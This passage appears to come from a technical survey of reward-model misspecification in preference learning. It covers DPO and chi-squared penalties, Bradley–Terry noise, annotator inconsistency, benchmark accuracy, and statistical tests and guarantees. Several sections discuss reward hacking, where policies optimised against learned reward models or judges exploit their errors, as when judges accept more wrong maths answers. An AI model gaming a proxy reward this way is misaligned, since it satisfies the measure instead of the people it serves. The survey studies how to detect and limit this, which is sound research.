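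An example from Huang and colleagues shows the effect of the choice of penalty. Given $n$ comparisons, the reference policy produces $a_0$ half the time, $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probability $1/(2n)$ each, and $a_3$ otherwise. The true rewards of $a_0$ through $a_3$ are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. The reward class contains the true reward and a second function that swaps the rewards of $a_1$ and $a_2$. About 14% of datasets contain neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$, and the fit may then pick the wrong function. No learner can tell from such data that $a_1$ is best, but a learner should at least do about as well as always choosing $a_0$. The table gives the loss relative to $a_0$ when the fit picks the wrong function, calculated for $n = 10{,}000$.

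| $\beta$ | DPO | $\chi$PO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.0012 |
| 0.054 | 0.25 | 0.0006 |
| 0.109 | 0.0098 | 0.028 |

At the two smaller values of $\beta$, DPO puts at least half its probability on $a_2$, which is worthless. It does well at $\beta = 0.109$, so careful tuning would prevent the failure in this example. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to argue that DPO can fail at every $\beta$.

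### What pessimism leaves in place

The main theorem for $\chi$PO bounds the loss by a multiple of

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^{\mathrm{opt}})\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ limits the implicit reward differences. The exponential factor comes from the flat ends of the logistic link and is already about 22,000 at $R_{\max} = 5$.

The theorem assumes that preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model and that the policy class $\Pi$ contains the optimal policy under the mixed penalty. The second assumption holds exactly when the implicit rewards include the true reward, up to a shift for each prompt, so too small a class can hurt $\chi$PO just as it can hurt DPO. For general preferences, Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a single-policy coverage guarantee, and they give a self-play version of $\chi$PO that needs better coverage.

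Their proof uses realizability to show that $\xi$ shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Without realizability, the pessimistic bound above still holds, but $\xi$ levels off, and so does the upper bound on the loss, $\xi\sqrt{2\,C(\pi^{\mathrm{opt}})}$. Lee and colleagues' lower bound depends on coverage and model error in the same way, so a better form of pessimism cannot remove this loss in general.

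Misspecification can also make the penalty too weak. When the only error comes from sampling, $\beta$ should shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. But if a developer sets $\beta = 1/\sqrt n$ while model error keeps $\xi$ at 0.05, the term $\xi^2/(8\beta)$ grows from 0.03 at 10,000 comparisons to 0.31 at a million. MinMaxDB had the same problem when its tuning assumed a correct class. To avoid it, the developer needs an upper bound on the model error before choosing $\beta$. Lee and colleagues point out that the one bound that is always available, which uses only the range of the rewards, may be too crude to help.

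Even a well-tuned penalty cannot correct errors on common responses. In the earlier example with short, medium and long answers, the true rewards were 0, 1 and 0, and the best-fitting reward proportional to length was zero for all three. Suppose $\pi_0$ produces each answer a third of the time. Since the fitted reward is the same for every answer, a pessimistic learner stays at $\pi_0$, so its average reward is one third and its loss is two thirds. The coverage bound is also two thirds, with $\xi = 2/3$, $C(\pi^{\mathrm{opt}}) = 3$ and $C(\hat\pi) = 1$. The data cover the best answer well, but neither more comparisons nor a different $\beta$ would lead the learner to it.

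## What misspecification implies for reward models in use

To apply these bounds, a developer needs to know how wrong a reward model is and in what way. Published measurements give only indirect evidence of misspecification, because wrong predictions can also come from noisy labels, too little data or poor training.

### Which noise a Bradley–Terry model allows

A Bradley–Terry model allows for some disagreement in the labels. If one response has a 70% chance of being preferred to another, even a perfect model predicts only 70% of those labels correctly. The model can also represent annotators who are less careful on some prompts than on others, provided that carelessness shrinks every reward difference for a prompt by the same factor. Scaling that prompt's rewards by the same factor then reproduces the comparison probabilities exactly.

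Random clicking causes more trouble. In a hypothetical example, three responses have rewards 4, 2 and 0, and a fifth of all labels are coin tosses. Each response then beats the next best 80.5% of the time, and the best beats the worst 88.6% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds of the best beating the worst should equal the sum of the log odds for the two adjacent pairs, but they are 2.05 and the sum is 2.83. No Bradley–Terry reward fits these numbers, even though every attentive annotator follows the model, because the coin tosses have in effect changed the link function.

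### Inconsistent annotators and cyclic judgements

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one person had rated two very similar items on a 100-point scale. In the PRISM dataset, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (19.9%). One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the scores differed by that much in 240 of 673 cases (35.7%), but more than half of the 673 cases involved prompts that differed in meaning. For the three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, the scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of 281 cases.

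Much of this inconsistency could be ordinary noise, but it was not symmetric. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These findings cast doubt on what the labels measure, but they do not test the Bradley–Terry form because the data are ratings, not comparisons.

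Disagreement between people raises a separate problem. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that attributes it partly to ambiguity and differing values. As the example with two annotator groups showed, combining the preferences of people with different values can produce data that no reward function fits. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds that a standard reward model represents disagreement by shrinking the gap between two rewards, so it can't distinguish a pair that sharply divides people from a pair nobody cares about.

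Evidence on cycles comes mostly from simulations and language models. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) divided annotators at random among the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the divisions produced a majority cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested language models as judges of long answers and found cycles in 4.7% of triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for Llama-3-8B.

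These rates do not rule out the Bradley–Terry model. A judge that follows it exactly, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, produces a cycle in 12.7% of triples if it judges each pair once. The rate is 2.8% when adjacent rewards differ by 2, and 25% when all three are equal. Noise is a possible explanation for a judge's cycles unless the judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a language model's cycles may come from several coherent orderings instead of noise around one.

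### Accuracy on current benchmarks

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six domains. For most prompts, the model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best model averaged 84.1%, scoring 98.4% on spotting off-topic answers but 66.3% on precise instructions. *Skill-RM* (2026) reported 85.0% for its own best system.

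Noisy test labels probably explain little of the shortfall, because Malik and colleagues verified most answers with programs, agreement between models or manual checks. But too little training data could explain some of it, so the scores do not measure misspecification.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B was right on 87.6% of easy pairs and 42.4% of hard pairs in RM-Bench, a test with pairs of answers. Noise alone would pull accuracy towards 50%, so a score below that suggests a systematic preference for some misleading feature. Altering the training data raised accuracy on hard pairs to 52.6% and lowered it on easy pairs to 82.0%. The network could therefore represent a reward that did better on hard pairs, so a small reward class cannot fully explain the original model's low accuracy on them.

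### Quality under increasing optimisation

According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Gao and colleagues found that the gap between fitted and true reward grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger, and later work found similar degradation in DPO.

Recent experiments often use best-of-$N$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ responses, as in the earlier example with rare responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used 1,000 prompts and values of $N$ up to 405. Of the three reward models it compared, the Bradley–Terry model gave its own selections the highest scores, but a separate reference model gave those selections the lowest. *APLOT* (2025) used 300 prompts and found that reference scores for the responses selected by several standard reward models levelled off or fell beyond a Kullback–Leibler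 divergence of 2 ($N \approx 19$).

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies by online DPO, with language models as judges. One policy's Elo rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with its final version.

All three experiments use another learned model as a proxy for true quality, and that model may share the errors of the model being tested. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, avoided this by using maths problems with known answers, and found that judges accepted more and more answers while accuracy stayed flat or fell.

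### What held-out accuracy leaves out

Held-out accuracy weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data, while an optimised policy concentrates on the responses that the reward model scores highest. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) describes two kinds of error that show the difference. One reward model reverses the order within the best 20% of responses and ranks everything else correctly. Another does the same with the worst 20%. Each is wrong only when both responses in a pair fall in the reversed group, so both models have an accuracy of 96%.

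The table shows the average true percentile of the response that best-of-$N$ selects, by direct calculation.

| $N$ | Best fifth reversed | Worst fifth reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 79 | 80 |
| 16 | 85 | 94 |
| 64 | 82 | 98 |

The two models are almost equally useful at $N = 4$, but by $N = 64$, increasing $N$ has begun to make the first one less useful.

Raychev and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in practice. Judges that reasoned before their verdict agreed with the reference model more often on existing stories than judges that answered directly. Yet policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings, and their average advantage across all eight was 126 Elo points. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy. The direct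 judges may have had an advantage because the reference model was also a direct judge from the same model family. When a different judge compared the best policies from two of the settings, it preferred those trained with direct judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive.

Benchmarks differ in how well they predict a reward model's usefulness. Malik and colleagues report a strong correlation between scores on their benchmark and best-of-$N$ results. They found a weaker relationship for reinforcement learning, where a high-scoring reward model could do badly if it came from a different model lineage than the policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations with later performance of only 0.26 for best-of-$N$ and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, though these were higher than the correlations for two other benchmarks. The values are consistent with rankings of only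 six models, so they could easily be due to chance.

### Testing for misspecification

Repeated labels on the same pair separate noise from model error. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be two independent labels for a pair, each 1 if the first response wins and 0 otherwise. If a model fitted to other data predicts $\hat p$ and the truth is $p^*$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_1-\hat p)(y_2-\hat p)\big] = (p^*-\hat p)^2.$$

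The average of this product over many pairs estimates the model's mean squared error with the label noise removed. If the pairs are evenly matched and each has two labels, detecting a typical error of 0.1 in win probability at two standard errors takes about 2,500 pairs. Detecting an error of 0.05 takes about 40,000.

The estimate covers only the kinds of pairs in the sample and does not identify the cause of the error. If the error stops falling as the training set grows, misspecification becomes a likely explanation. Repeated labels also can't reveal a shared misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" looks consistent.

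Summing the log odds around a cycle of comparisons tests the Bradley–Terry form itself, because the sum is zero if the form holds. The log odds must come from repeated labels or from a more flexible model, since those of a fitted Bradley–Terry model sum to zero even when the form is wrong. In the earlier example with a linear link, the sum was about $-0.50$. Distinguishing that from zero at two standard errors takes about 330 labels on each of the three pairs.

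A developer can also run this test with only one label per pair. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the two directions of a cycle are equally likely, whatever the rewards. The developer can order each triple by rewards predicted from separate data, then count how often each direction occurs. In the linear example, 62% of cycles go one way, and about 500 such triples would reveal the imbalance. Different annotators must label the three pairs, since one person with a consistent ranking never produces a cycle. Violations in opposite directions can cancel across triples, so the test can miss them.

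Neither version detects a reward class that is too small, because the true preferences then still follow a Bradley–Terry model.

Refitting on differently chosen pairs can detect all three kinds of misspecification. If the model is correct, the choice of pairs affects only the precision of the fit. A developer could fit the model once to close comparisons and once to lopsided ones, then check whether the two fits agree on a common set of pairs. In the earlier one-feature example, the fitted weight was 0.4 from one pair and $-0.2$ from another. The split must not depend on which item won, and random splits of the same size show how much disagreement to expect from chance. This test misses errors that both fits share, such as overrating a style that appears in neither dataset.

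Fresh comparisons between the optimised policy and a reference policy measure the reward model's error on the responses the policy now produces. If the reward model predicts that the new policy wins 80% of the time and people prefer it only 60% of the time, 100 comparisons are enough to detect the gap. Rare faults are harder to find, since annotators must read about 3,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one response out of 1,000. The comparisons also provide no information about good responses that the policy never produces, as in the lock-in example, and their results go out of date when the policy is trained further.

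### New comparisons and richer models

Collecting new human comparisons as the policy changes relaxes the assumption that the original data cover the responses the policy will produce. Both the responses and the labels must be new. In the experiment by Raychev and colleagues, each update used fresh stories from the current policy, but the judge stayed fixed, and one policy's rating fell by 300 points. New labels don't fix a class that is too small, and earlier examples showed that refitting it can make the learner oscillate.

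Richer preference models relax the assumption that one reward function explains every comparison. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which scores pairs of responses and can represent cyclic preferences. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling* keeps a reward but lets the amount of disagreement vary. On four datasets with divided annotators, it reports better preference predictions and better trained policies than its baselines.

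Even with a richer model, we still have to choose what to optimise. A response that half of people love and half hate has the same average win rate as one that everybody finds acceptable. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, therefore train a policy to avoid its worst outcomes as well as to win on average. They report better safety results and no statistically significant loss in win rate. All these methods need a model class that contains a good enough preference model.

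### Variance reduction and ensembles

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines a simple reward model with a richer auxiliary model. Its method, VRPO, starts from the usual loss on the observed labels. It subtracts the expected loss on the observed pairs under the auxiliary model, then adds the expected loss under the same model on new pairs drawn from the reference policy. If the reference policy is known, these two corrections cancel on average even when the auxiliary model is wrong, and they remove some of the noise when it is good.

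The method is doubly robust, which means that it needs either the reference policy or the auxiliary model to be correct, but not both. This guarantee applies when the simple reward model is itself correctly specified. For a misspecified model, the paper shows that the expected loss of the learned policy is approximately

$$R(\bar\theta) + \mathrm{tr}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\,\big[-\nabla^2 J(\bar\theta)\big]\Big),$$

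where $\hat\theta$ is the estimate, $\bar\theta$ is the pseudo-true parameter, $R$ is the policy loss and $J$ is the average true reward. VRPO shrinks the second term and leaves the first unchanged. In the example with short, medium and long answers, it would still converge to a reward of zero for all three, only with fewer comparisons.

Reducing variance can still help a lot when data are limited. On a dialogue dataset, VRPO had a win rate of about 80% against DPO, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The improvement was modest on a summarisation dataset, which the paper attributes to a misspecified reference policy.

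Ensembles average several reward models or use a conservative estimate where the models disagree. They rely less on any single fit being reliable, but they require the members' errors to differ. If $k$ models share an error of mean square $s^2$ and each adds an independent error of mean square $v^2$, their average has a mean squared error of $s^2 + v^2/k$. Models from the same class, fitted to the same kind of data, share the error of the pseudo-true reward, so adding more models does not remove it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites two experimental studies from 2023 that fit this calculation, in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it.

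### Limits on optimisation

Limiting optimisation means the reward model only has to be accurate near the reference policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller Kullback–Leibler penalties to more exploitation of reward errors. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes theoretical work in which a fixed reward error makes best-of-$N$ perform worse at large $N$, with a chi-squared penalty as the proposed remedy.

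Too strict a limit also reduces how much the policy improves. When Raychev and colleagues lowered the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.002 with a direct judge, the policy's peak rating rose from below 400 to above 1,100. The best limit therefore depends on the reward model, and finding it requires some independent measure of quality.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true reward changes direction at most once as $N$ grows. If true reward rises at first, a developer can increase $N$ until fresh human comparisons show a decline. But true reward can also fall first and rise later, and a developer who followed this rule would then stop too soon.

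### Do approximate reward models suffice?

Sun and colleagues require only that a reward model rank responses correctly, and *Chasing the Tail* finds that ranking the best ones correctly is enough. Some experiments support the view that an imperfect reward model can still be useful. In Raychev and colleagues' study, training a direct judge on preference data raised the peak rating of its policy from 476 to 961, and larger direct judges generally did even better, though all of these judges were imperfect.

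Developers can predict the benefit of mild optimisation. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) shows that when a policy moves a small divergence $d$ from the reference, human-rated quality rises by about $A\sqrt d + Bd$. The coefficient $A$ is $\sqrt2$ times the correlation between human and model scores, multiplied by the standard deviation of the human scores. The coefficient $B$ depends on the quality of the items with extreme model scores, which the correlation does not capture. Estimates from one set of rated items predicted the gains on other items better than three simple baselines did. But the test only covered divergences up to 0.10, and even best-of-two sampling has a divergence of up to 0.19. When the researchers trained a model, it achieved about half the gain that the idealised calculation gives.

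The opposing argument is that a policy chosen to maximise the fitted reward favours responses whose rewards the model overestimates. The coverage bound and the error-regret theorems show how much a small average error can then degrade the policy.

Accuracy cannot settle the dispute, because a less accurate reward model can select better responses. Suppose the fitted reward equals the true reward plus an independent error, where the true reward and the error are Gaussian with equal variance. This model orders only 75% of pairs correctly, but half of any apparent improvement is real, so stronger selection always helps. Best-of-64 sampling with this model picks a response at about the 90th percentile on average. With the 96%-accurate model that reverses the top fifth, it reaches only the 82nd percentile, and stronger selection makes the result worse. The dispute therefore depends on how errors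 are distributed among the highest-scoring responses. Optimists have the better case for best-of-four sampling, which rarely reaches the extremes. For long training runs against a fixed reward model, the burden of proof should be on the optimists.

### A guarantee a developer could defend

A developer can defend a claim about one finished policy without assuming any preference model. Suppose annotators compare its answers with those of a reference policy on 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, without knowing which is which, and prefer the new policy 58% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate in that population of prompts and annotators is about 55% to 61%. The comparisons must be new, because the estimate would be too high if the developer had also used them to choose among several versions of the policy.

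This guarantee does not show that the policy is close to the best one available, and it does not rule out rare but serious failures. If preferences contain cycles, the policy may also lose to other alternatives.

Best-of-$N$ sampling also guarantees a limit on such failures. It makes no response more than $N$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so it multiplies a fault's frequency by at most $N$, however wrong the reward model is. If reviewers find no case of the fault in 30,000 responses from the reference policy, the fault's frequency under that policy is below about 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. With $N = 16$, at most about 16 responses in 10,000 would then have the fault. Ordinary reinforcement learning provides no such limit, so a developer who uses it would have to check the trained policy directly.
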